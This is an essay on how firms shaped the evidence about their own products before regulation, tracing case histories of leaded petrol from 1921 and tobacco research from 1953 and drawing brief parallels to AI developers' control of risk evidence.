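# How Industries Shaped the Evidence Before Regulation, from Leaded Petrol to AI

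## Why firms supply the first evidence about their own products

A government that wants to restrict a product has to base its case on an evidentiary record, meaning the studies, data, testimony and reports that a regulator, legislature or court can consult. While a product is new, much of that record comes from the firms that sell it. Leaded petrol, tobacco, PFAS (long-lasting fluorinated chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam), financial derivatives and social media were each on the market for years before governments set firm rules for them. During those years, what the makers studied and chose to release affected what officials could know. Governments are now writing early rules for AI, and its developers hold much of the evidence about its risks. The concern in every case is skew, which means that the record leans systematically towards one conclusion, whether or not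 any single study is fraudulent.

Firms hold the early evidence about their products for fairly ordinary reasons. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a firm works closely with its product, deals with the customers, has data that nobody else can get, and wants early warning of anything that might cause a scandal. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice the fibre's effects on the lungs, because the sick people were their own employees. Technology companies also have far larger research budgets than the richest academic laboratories, and their products collect data on users as they run.

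Sometimes outsiders cannot even obtain the substance. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023), a study of what PFAS makers knew and when, notes that nobody sold radiolabelled PFOA until at least 1990. Toxicologists use this tagged form of PFOA, one of the main PFAS, to trace the chemical through the body, so the lack of a supplier may have held research back.

A firm that finds evidence of a problem with its product does not always hide it. Many problems are small, and the firm fixes them or recalls the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the incentive to keep quiet is strongest when every remedy would reduce profit.

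### What a regulator has to show

Regulators usually need more than suspicion to act. After someone notices a possible harm, researchers have to show that the product causes it, and officials need evidence that the proposed remedy is practical and worth its cost. Opponents can contest every step. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes how tobacco companies attacked the choice of studies and the statistics behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1992 classification of second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. The agency revised its report where the criticism had merit, and its scientific advisory board approved the result, but the volume of industry comments probably delayed publication. In 1998 the industry won a court ruling against the assessment on procedural grounds.

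US law later made such challenges easier. The Information Quality Act, which the tobacco company Philip Morris did most to bring about, lets outside parties dispute the science behind an agency's decision. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that chemical, food and fossil-fuel companies spent the Act's first five years contesting minor points in many separate studies that had been convincing when taken together.

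Whether having little or no evidence helps or hurts a firm depends on the burden of proof, the rule that settles who must produce evidence and who loses if there is none. Suppose a company sells a new floor varnish that damages the liver of one user in a thousand, and nobody has studied it. If the regulator must prove harm, the varnish stays on sale, and the company can truthfully say there is no evidence of harm, though without any studies this would be equally true of a harmless varnish and a deadly one. If the company must prove safety, the same lack of evidence keeps the varnish off the market. A small study adds little. If researchers follow 300 users and would detect every case of liver damage, there is still about a 74 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 300) that they find none.

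Manufacturers began commercial production of PFAS in the 1940s, and scientists long presumed the chemicals were biologically inert. Gaber and colleagues searched a medical database for work on PFAS toxicity from 1940 to 2002 and found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

Some laws put the burden of proof on the seller. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the European Union must apply for approval of the active substance and submit toxicity studies with the application. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company, but the company still commissions most of the evidence in its application.

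### Where the record can change

Many studies have found a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question. Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* makes the same point about drug, tobacco, food and chemical research, where the effect persists after researchers allow for flaws in method. The effect must therefore enter elsewhere, and there are at least seven places where it can. A firm can use any of them without making up data.

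Firms first influence the evidence when they choose which questions to fund. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40 per cent focused on lack of physical activity and 10 per cent on highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, and all the projects may have been honest and well run. Distraction research is sound research on other causes of a harm, funded because it draws attention away from the product. The percentages are consistent with distraction research, but they cannot establish what the sponsors intended.

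On study design, the same review cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. The results of such a trial can be correct, but a doctor can't use them to judge whether the new drug is better than a competitor's.

Firms can change the scientific record without changing any scientist's mind, by funding honest scientists whose existing methods or views happen to favour the industry. Their work then grows relative to other work, a process called industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of anti-arrhythmic drugs, which doctors prescribe to steady the heartbeat. Drug companies supported only researchers whose methods tended to find these drugs safe and effective, and did not have to tell them what to conclude. Many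 of the researchers became prominent in their field because of this funding.

Independent researchers also need data, and the terms of access can bias what they find. Social media companies that let academics download posts typically require them to delete anything the company later removes. The companies cite privacy, which is a respectable reason. But they remove posts that break their rules, so researchers who follow the terms will undercount harmful content.

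Firms can also distort the evidence without making a false statement, by publishing results that suit them and holding back the rest. Outsiders seldom know what a firm has held back. Antidepressants are an exception, because companies had registered their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to support marketing approval. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* recounts how Turner and colleagues traced 74 registered trials of 12 drugs and found published results for 51. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 positive, and *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that all but one of those 38 appeared in journals. By subtraction, only 14 of the other 36 did. (The second paper puts the number of unpublished trials at 26, but the 31 per cent it gives beside that figure fits 23.) By the FDA's verdict, then, 73 per cent of the published trials were positive, compared with 51 per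 cent of all the registered trials.

A firm can still dispute the meaning of studies that are already public. The tobacco industry promoted a rule that regulators should reject evidence unless it showed a relative risk above two, meaning that exposure more than doubled the rate of disease. Legg and colleagues note that the relative risks for second-hand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have blocked action on both without changing any data. Scientists have good reasons to be wary of weak associations, which makes the tactic hard to tell from ordinary criticism. One clue is inconsistency. Egilman and Billings, quoted by Legg and colleagues, observed that companies asked for animal evidence when human studies of a suspected carcinogen were positive, and for human evidence when animal studies were positive.

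The last step is submission to the regulator. EU law requires a pesticide company to include every study it has performed in its application. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) identified 35 studies of harm to the developing nervous system that companies had given to the American EPA and for which the European file could also be examined. Companies had not disclosed 9 of these studies to the European authorities. Such an omission may well break the disclosure rule, but everything that remains in the file can still be sound and true.

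The scope of an application can have a similar effect. The companies seeking renewed approval for the weedkiller glyphosate and four of its salts submitted no animal study of this type that met the test guidelines. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) found that one of the companies had sponsored such a study in 2001, and that it showed an effect on the motor activity of rat offspring. The study tested a fifth salt, which the application did not cover.

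### Three classifications

Researchers have sorted these practices in several ways. *Corporate Manipulation of Research* (White and Bero, 2010) uses six categories, based on documents, mostly from litigation, about five industries: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, lead, vinyl chloride and the industries whose dust causes silicosis. A company may manipulate the research question, fund and publish favourable work, suppress unfavourable work, distort public discussion of research, change scientific standards, or take favourable findings straight to officials and the public.

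Legg and colleagues applied those six labels line by line to 68 publications about corporate influence on science, adding a category whenever a practice did not fit. They ended with 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics, across eight industries. Four of the broad strategies are to influence how scientists conduct and publish research, how people interpret it, how far it reaches and how policymakers use it. The fifth is to build trust in the industry as a source. Much of the material on policymaking was new to this kind of work. White and Bero had already listed standard-setting as a way to manipulate research. Legg and colleagues added changes to government's own rules, such as mandatory business impact assessments, which make officials more dependent on industry data.

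The newest classification comes from *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025), which draws on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe what developers of general-purpose AI could do with evidence about risk. It names four kinds of practice. Information generation covers what research takes place and how. Visibility covers who sees the results, inside and outside the firm. Perceived credibility covers how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it, and acknowledgment covers whether the firm recognises a risk at all.

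The three schemes line up only loosely with the seven points above:

| Point in the record | White and Bero | Legg and colleagues | Ezell and Bucknall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Research question | Conduct and publication | Generation |
| Study design | Research question | Conduct and publication | Generation |
| Funding | Favourable research | Conduct and publication; trust | Generation |
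| Access to data | No clear place | Conduct and publication; reach | Visibility |
| Publication | Favourable research; suppression | Conduct and publication | Visibility |
| Interpretation | Public discussion; standards | Interpretation; policymaking | Credibility |
| Submission to the regulator | Suppression; direct dissemination | Reach; policymaking | Visibility |

Acknowledgment has no row in the table because it comes before there is anything to record. It matters most where a firm is legally required to tell a regulator when it learns that its product may cause harm. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires this of chemical makers. A firm that avoids learning of a harm has nothing to report. Lawyers have also seen an advantage in such ignorance in litigation. In a 1986 memo that Bero quotes, the corporate counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson advised that its affiliate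 British American Tobacco should stop producing information helpful to plaintiffs in Canada, Germany and Brazil.

Legg and colleagues built on White and Bero, and all three schemes draw heavily on tobacco, drugs and chemicals, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. The categories also fit some cases better than others. Gaber and colleagues looked for White and Bero's six categories in 39 internal PFAS documents and found plenty of suppression and distortion, but no sign that the companies had funded favourable research or aimed it at particular audiences. With so few documents, that absence could easily be due to which ones happened to survive.

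### How historians know what firms knew

Most of this knowledge comes from lawsuits. During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which a settlement or a court can then make public. *The ‘snowball effect’* reports that the tobacco cases of the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages. The main archive, at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds over 24 million documents from the tobacco, drug, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries, according to *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Consortium of the Center to End Corporate Harm, 2026). The paper lists whistleblowers and freedom-of-information laws as further sources.

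The usual method is to compare the date of a finding inside the company with the date it became public. This gives good evidence of what a particular firm knew, which published papers cannot provide. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, only the internal documents made it possible to examine how the industry developed and presented results to suit its lobbying. Law firms on both sides of lawsuits also hire historians as expert witnesses, and the lead industry used some to argue that until the 1950s it knew little about the effect of lead paint on children.

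The archives opened by lawsuits are a poor guide to how often firms skew the evidence. An industry whose early evidence was sound is unlikely to be sued over it, so it leaves no archive for comparison. Suppose that ten out of a hundred industries skewed their evidence and lawsuits opened the files of five of them. If sixty had skewed their evidence and lawsuits still opened only five, a historian would find the same five damning archives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Disinformation Playbook*, an advocacy group's catalogue of such tactics, attributes them to a small minority of companies. That may be right, but the litigation files cannot confirm or refute it.

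The error can also make an industry look better than it was. Legg and colleagues documented all 19 of their narrower strategies in tobacco and 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, but only 12 in the extractive industries and 10 in gambling. They warn against reading the lower counts as better conduct, because litigation has not made those industries' files public in the same way. A firm that concealed a harm well enough might never be sued.

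A fairer estimate of frequency has to start from a list of studies drawn up before their results were known. The FDA's register of antidepressant trials was such a list, and the American pesticide files were a partial one. Both exist because companies needed permission to sell these products. Products that need no permission usually have no such list, and this was the case for cigarettes, PFAS and social media for much of their history.

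## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

No American company needed permission to put lead in petrol in the 1920s. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped car engines from knocking. Knocking, the noise of fuel burning too fast inside the cylinder, had kept carmakers from using higher compression, which gets more work out of each gallon. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* names GM, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont as the principal developers. Sales began on 1 February 1923. The next year GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the fuel under a name that did not include the word "lead".

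In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) traces the response through government letters. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the risk, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental results, though he still expected the average street to be almost free of lead.

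### The Bureau of Mines agreement

GM and DuPont realised that few people would trust a private study, and the Public Health Service had no money for a public one. In September 1923 GM arranged to pay the US Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, to test the exhaust. Letters from the U.S. Bureau of Mines (1923) show that Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, wanted a condition that the Bureau issue no press or progress reports during the work, because newspapers might print scare headlines. The Bureau remained free to publish its final results. Its superintendent in Pittsburgh told a colleague that he avoided the word "lead" in internal letters in case one reached the press.

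In June 1924 GM obtained the right to see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked the Bureau to add "and approval", and the Bureau agreed. This gave the company a veto over a government study of its own product, an issue that also arises in contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators. Rosner and Markowitz report no occasion on which Ethyl used the veto. It may not have needed to, since the results were favourable. The ban on publicity did not stop a GM research director from telling the American Medical Association in July 1924, months before the Bureau published anything, that the study would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

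At the end of October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz count five deaths and 35 severe poisonings among 49 workers, while *Ethyl lead gas history* gives seven deaths. The US Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the last of the five died. It had found no lead poisoning in animals that breathed exhaust from leaded petrol, and it thought lead was unlikely to build up to dangerous levels in the streets.

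The dead men had handled the concentrated compound, so their deaths did not contradict the Bureau's finding about exhaust. But the deaths drew attention to who had paid for the study. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected to GM's money and to the experimental conditions, and Cecil Drinker of Harvard called the report inadequate. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. The Bureau's full report, *Experimental studies on the effect of ethyl gasoline and its combustion products* (Sayers, Yant and colleagues, 1927), was addressed on its title page to GM and Ethyl.

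The *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial endorsing the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. Readers did not know that its author, Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was a consultant to Ethyl. According to Rosner (2026), the journal's editors discovered his committee seat only in 1985, when they checked their archive, and published what amounted to an apology.

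### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought company representatives, scientists and trade unionists together in Washington. He told them that no federal law would let the Public Health Service restrict the fuel, even if it proved harmful. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and argued that only proven facts could justify stopping it. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who did research for Ethyl, promised that the company would withdraw the fuel at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public.

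Henderson estimated that danger from the carbon monoxide already measured in New York's streets. He calculated that a person there would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours if none of it stuck in the muffler, and he cited a toxicologist's view that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. His estimate was rough and the margin was thin, but somebody could have tested it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which Henderson had warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

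Some of the fuel's defenders were less sure in private than in public. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the fuel for Ethyl, wrote to a federal official shortly before the conference that he was convinced there was some hazard. He wanted "unprejudiced persons" to study the hazard around garages and filling stations, and asked the official to keep his remarks confidential.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. It specified that only public funds should pay for the investigation.

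### The study of 252 men

The committee decided to examine people who had already used the fuel, because a new experiment could last only a few months. James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest. All 252 were adult men. Four doctors examined each man, and only the first knew whether the man had worked with leaded petrol. This doctor gave him a random number, which the other doctors and the laboratory used instead of his name, an unusually careful form of blinding for 1925.

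Leake's team looked for symptoms, measured the strength of the forearm muscles (which lead weakens), and counted red blood cells with stippling, the dark dots that lead can cause. They also measured lead in faeces. The table shows the faecal results as percentages of the men who gave samples, calculated from the figures of the Surgeon General's committee (1926). Amounts are in milligrams of lead per gram of ash.

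| Group | Men | Work | Above 0.1 mg | Above 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, unleaded petrol | 35% | 6% |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded petrol | 34% | 2% |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded | 47% | 6% |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded | 71% | 15% |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 98% | 83% |

Leaded petrol had no visible effect on the drivers but appeared to affect the garage workers, and the blood counts also suggested this. None of the men who used leaded petrol had clear symptoms of lead poisoning, whereas the doctors found 14 definite or slight cases in the factories. Those cases showed that the examination could detect industrial poisoning, but not that it could detect anything milder. Almost any other group would also look healthy compared with the factory workers.

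The dust in the garages deserved more attention than it got. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reported 3.4 to 22.3 milligrams of lead per gram in six samples of sweepings from garages that handled leaded petrol, and 0.2 to 2.4 in five samples from the other garages. The committee said the data were too incomplete to tell whether the dust exposure was greater with leaded petrol. It had some reason for caution, since the samples came from different surfaces and the air measurements showed no clear difference.

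The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It acknowledged that the median exposure was about two years, that the groups were small, and that wider use might create quite different conditions. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of petrol sales in either city, so the study gave little evidence about streets where every car burned it. The study also included no children. The committee warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease in susceptible people. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

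### Kehoe's laboratory and the threshold argument

The government did not continue the research. *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* (Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues, 1928) began by citing the committee's call for more research. As Rosner and Markowitz point out, Kehoe then reversed the committee's advice on funding. He wrote that "the industry most concerned" should pay for further studies, with the Public Health Service supervising. Ethyl paid the University of Cincinnati for the work, and from 1930 to 1965 Kehoe directed the university's Kettering Laboratory, which dominated research on the subject.

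Over these years Kehoe developed an argument in four steps. People naturally absorb lead from food and water. The body excretes roughly what it absorbs, so it reaches a balance. Lead causes poisoning only above a threshold, which Kehoe put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Ordinary people were well below this threshold, so leaded petrol did not endanger them. (American health authorities now use 3.5 micrograms to identify children with unusually high exposure.)

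The first step depended on finding lead in people who supposedly had no special exposure to it. Kehoe had reasoned this way at the 1925 conference. Laboratory staff who worked with the additive excreted lead, but so did his control subjects, so he considered the amounts unimportant. Flinn immediately objected that he could find lead in the stools of only 18 or 19 of the 28 men supposedly poisoned at Standard Oil's plant, which suggested that lead was not normal in everyone.

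Kehoe's control animals had absorbed lead too. He explained that the storerooms had filled up, so returned cans of the concentrated additive were kept in the animals' room. The controls in the government study had also been exposed to lead, though less obviously. Ten laboratory workers in Washington with no known exposure all excreted some lead. The investigators suspected plumbing, and telegrams to other cities confirmed that many homes got their water through lead pipes. In the 1930s Kehoe examined villagers in rural Mexico, hoping to find people untouched by modern industry. They also excreted lead, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

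A control group shows what would happen without an exposure only if its members have not been exposed. Suppose that a body with no industrial lead in it contains 1 unit of lead. Pipes, paint, tinned food and exhaust have raised everyone in a city to 100 units, and garage work adds another 20. A study that compares garage workers with their neighbours would find only 20 per cent more lead in the workers. If the first 100 units have already damaged everyone's health, the comparison misses that damage because both groups share it. A larger study would only measure the 20-unit difference more precisely.

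### Patterson separates normal from natural

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Stray lead contaminated his samples so badly that he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he used measurements of lead in rocks, soil and seawater to estimate how much a human body would contain if nobody mined or smelted the metal. He concluded that the typical American carried about a hundred times that natural amount.

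Kehoe and Patterson testified in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe maintained that the public's exposure was harmless. Patterson told the senators that health officials had confused typical lead levels with natural ones, and criticised the officials for relying on the industry for evidence. Three years later he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had increased more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

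This work refuted the first step of Kehoe's argument, but did not by itself show that the extra lead hurt anyone. A level a hundred times the natural one could still be below a threshold for harm. Scientific opinion did not change immediately. When the EPA proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, its staff had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The agency went ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm, a position much closer to Henderson's in 1925 than to Howard's.

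### Needleman's children

The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for harm in children who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, he and his colleagues measured lead in the teeth of schoolchildren from two towns near Boston, then compared 58 children with high levels to 100 with low levels. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the mother's education and the parents' IQ. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also rated 2,146 children for problems such as distractibility, and reported more problems at each higher level of lead.

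All of these children had some lead in their bodies, so Needleman had no lead-free control group either. But he compared children at the two ends of a wide range of lead levels, which made a difference easier to detect. In the teachers' ratings, problems also increased with dose. If the low-lead children had also suffered some harm, the 4.5-point gap would understate lead's effect.

The study had real weaknesses. It was observational, and critics questioned which children Needleman had excluded and how he had adjusted for family background. In 1983 an EPA panel decided that the results neither supported nor refuted his conclusion. Needleman reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the finding. In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been experts for the industry side in a lawsuit over lead contamination. The University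 of Pittsburgh held hearings and cleared him in 1992. Federal reviewers also cleared him in 1994 but found errors in the paper, and Needleman published a correction.

Other researchers' data settled the scientific question. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from infancy. IQ fell as blood lead rose, most steeply below 10 micrograms per decilitre, far under Kehoe's threshold.

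### The phase-out and its cost

Leaded petrol was already declining by 1979. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they needed unleaded fuel regardless of what anyone believed about lead's effects on children. The EPA had also issued limits on lead in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld them against Ethyl in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, closely tracking the fall in lead used in petrol. This provided a test that comparing neighbours could not, because exposure had dropped for nearly everyone at once. The EPA cut the permitted amount sharply in 1985 and 1986, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits the final stage to a partnership led by the United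 Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization.

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or about 2.6 per person. They combined blood surveys with records of petrol use to reconstruct exposure in years without surveys. The blood surveys measured lead from every source, so paint and pipes account for some of the loss. The total is a modelled estimate and could be well off, but the loss would still be large unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

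### Could anyone have known in the 1920s?

Defenders of the early decisions can say, largely correctly, that the science of the day could not detect this kind of harm. Leake's chemists made serious errors measuring samples with less than 0.2 milligrams of lead until they obtained purer reagents, and even then they expected an average error of about 0.05 milligrams. Doctors recognised lead poisoning by colic, palsy and delirium. None of the committee's tests would have detected a loss of four or five IQ points in children who seemed well, and two years of exposure was too short to reveal slowly developing disease in adults.

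The defence is much weaker for the decades that followed. Leake's team had measured lead in garage dust and in garage workers with the tools of 1925. It could have returned to the same garages every few years as leaded petrol grew from 5 per cent of local sales to nearly all of them, and added children to the study. It might not have found brain damage, but it would have had a fair chance of seeing lead levels rise. The committee had asked for almost exactly this. Instead, the main source of new evidence was a laboratory paid by the seller, who had promised to withdraw the product only if someone proved it dangerous.

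## Tobacco, 1953 to 2006

Unlike Ethyl, cigarette companies had no head start in research. By the end of 1953, scientists they did not fund had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies therefore tried to influence which studies were done next and how people interpreted the existing ones.

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939. Two much larger studies appeared in 1950. Both used the case-control method, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients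 without cancer. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients with other diseases. Two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer (647/2 divided by 622/27).

Studies like these depend on patients' memories, and some unknown trait might make people both smoke and develop cancer. An experiment can rule out such a trait. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted condensed cigarette tar on the backs of 81 mice, and 44 per cent developed skin cancer, while none of the mice painted with the solvent alone did. The tar clearly could cause cancer, though a mouse's back is a poor stand-in for a human lung.

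Some scientists remained unconvinced. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the companies, dated the scientific consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. So for about ten years, cigarette companies could truthfully say that experts disagreed. But Kessler also found that the companies had acknowledged the link in internal documents in the 1950s while denying it in public.

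### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The US Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 brief that summarises the findings of the later trial, describes what they agreed. No company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others. Normally a firm with a safer product has a reason to publish evidence against its competitors, so the agreement threatened to close off a useful source of information. (It did not stop the companies from promoting "light" and low-tar cigarettes, in campaigns that the trial court found misleading.)

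John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not injurious and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would distribute the money.

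That March a Philip Morris executive, George Weissman, said that if the company knew it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". Kehoe had made a similar promise for leaded petrol in 1925. In both cases the seller would judge whether anyone had proved harm, and the cigarette companies maintained for more than forty years that nobody had.

Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that ran the research committee for its first few years, advised in a 1954 memo that the purpose of any activity at that stage "should be reassurance of the public". *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), an investigation by the journal *Science*, quotes the memo.

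### Who chose the research

The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, looked much like any other funder of medical science. Researchers applied for grants, and a board of respected scientists judged the applications. The committee's first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had long believed that heredity largely determined who got cancer. His existing views were useful to the companies, so his appointment is a plausible case of industrial selection. The committee also hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

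By 1994 the Council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. Most of the grants that *Science* examined had little obvious connection with the health effects of smoking. They paid for work on cell receptors, the immune system and genes that can cause cancer. Although this work could help explain cancer, little of it was useful to a regulator deciding whether cigarettes caused the disease.

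James Glenn, the Council's president, defended this choice before Congress in 1994. He said that nobody had been able to show that smoking by itself caused any disease, and that basic research offered the best chance of understanding the mechanisms. By this reasoning, the case against cigarettes remained unproven as long as there were gaps in cell biology. But people can establish that something is dangerous long before they know how it causes harm. Doll and Hill's comparison was informative in 1950 even though nobody knew what tar did to a lung cell.

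The companies also benefited from the scientists' reputations. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital complained in 1994 that when tobacco companies were sued over smokers' deaths, they defended themselves by naming the Council's board members, grant holders and their institutions. This implied that eminent scientists thought the link between smoking and disease was not yet established. The health economist Kenneth Warner called the strategy "innocence by association".

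### Special projects

In 1966 the industry's lawyers began to make many of the Council's funding decisions directly, without the scientific board's approval. Between 1972 and 1991 at least $14.6 million went to "special projects". Bero reports that lawyers selected these projects and helped to design them and spread the results. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* describes the companies' chief lawyers overseeing them, mainly to develop friendly witnesses for lawsuits and government hearings.

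Law firms also paid for research. Some of it examined whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet could account for illness in smokers. These factors were worth checking, since any of them might distort a comparison between smokers and non-smokers, but the sponsors also had a use for the answers in court. Bero concludes that some of the work served to draw attention away from tobacco, which makes it distraction research. Having lawyers in charge also let the companies claim that attorney-client privilege protected the results from disclosure.

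In a 1978 memo to the chairman of Brown & Williamson, the company's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that the Council had begun as a public relations effort and that its special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might serve as industry witnesses. The Council's scientific standing came from its larger grant programme, which awarded $243 million. The special projects, which produced testimony, received only about 6 per cent as much, though the two figures cover different periods.

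### The scientists' defence

Many of the people who took the Council's money deny that it influenced them, and they are probably right. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who sat on the board for ten years, told *Science* that no undue pressure ever came up. Peter Vogt, a virologist on the board, compared its reviews to those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Harold Varmus, later director of the NIH, took a grant in the 1980s because his laboratory was deeply in debt, and worried at the time that the industry would claim him as a supporter. In 1998 the *Minnesota Daily* found that even opponents of tobacco considered the basic research solid.

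Some grant holders also reported harm. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist in California, published a Council-funded study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found more heart disease in smokers than non-smokers. The Council took the unusual step of issuing a press release, in which it declared that the study had made no suggestion of cause and effect. Friedman considered the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder, though he thought it went too far to say that the Council had "trashed" him.

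At trial, the companies made the Council's independence part of their defence. Philip Morris USA's *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* is the written testimony of a biochemist who directed the Council's science from 1991. It covers the Surgeon General's citations of research the Council funded, and what its grant holders published on links between smoking and disease.

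This defence would be a good answer to a charge that the Council bought results, but it does not answer the charge that the companies steered the choice of questions and used the scientists' names. A flawless study of cancer genes can still help a company argue that the causes of cancer are mysterious. Poor research would have served the companies worse, because the names attached to it would have impressed few people. Checking the grants one by one for errors or interference would therefore miss most of the skew. An auditor would have to examine which questions the whole programme covered and what the sponsor did with the answers.

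### The memo about doubt

The best-known evidence of the companies' intentions is a 1969 Brown & Williamson document. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes its central line, "Doubt is our product". The document describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a means of "establishing a controversy".

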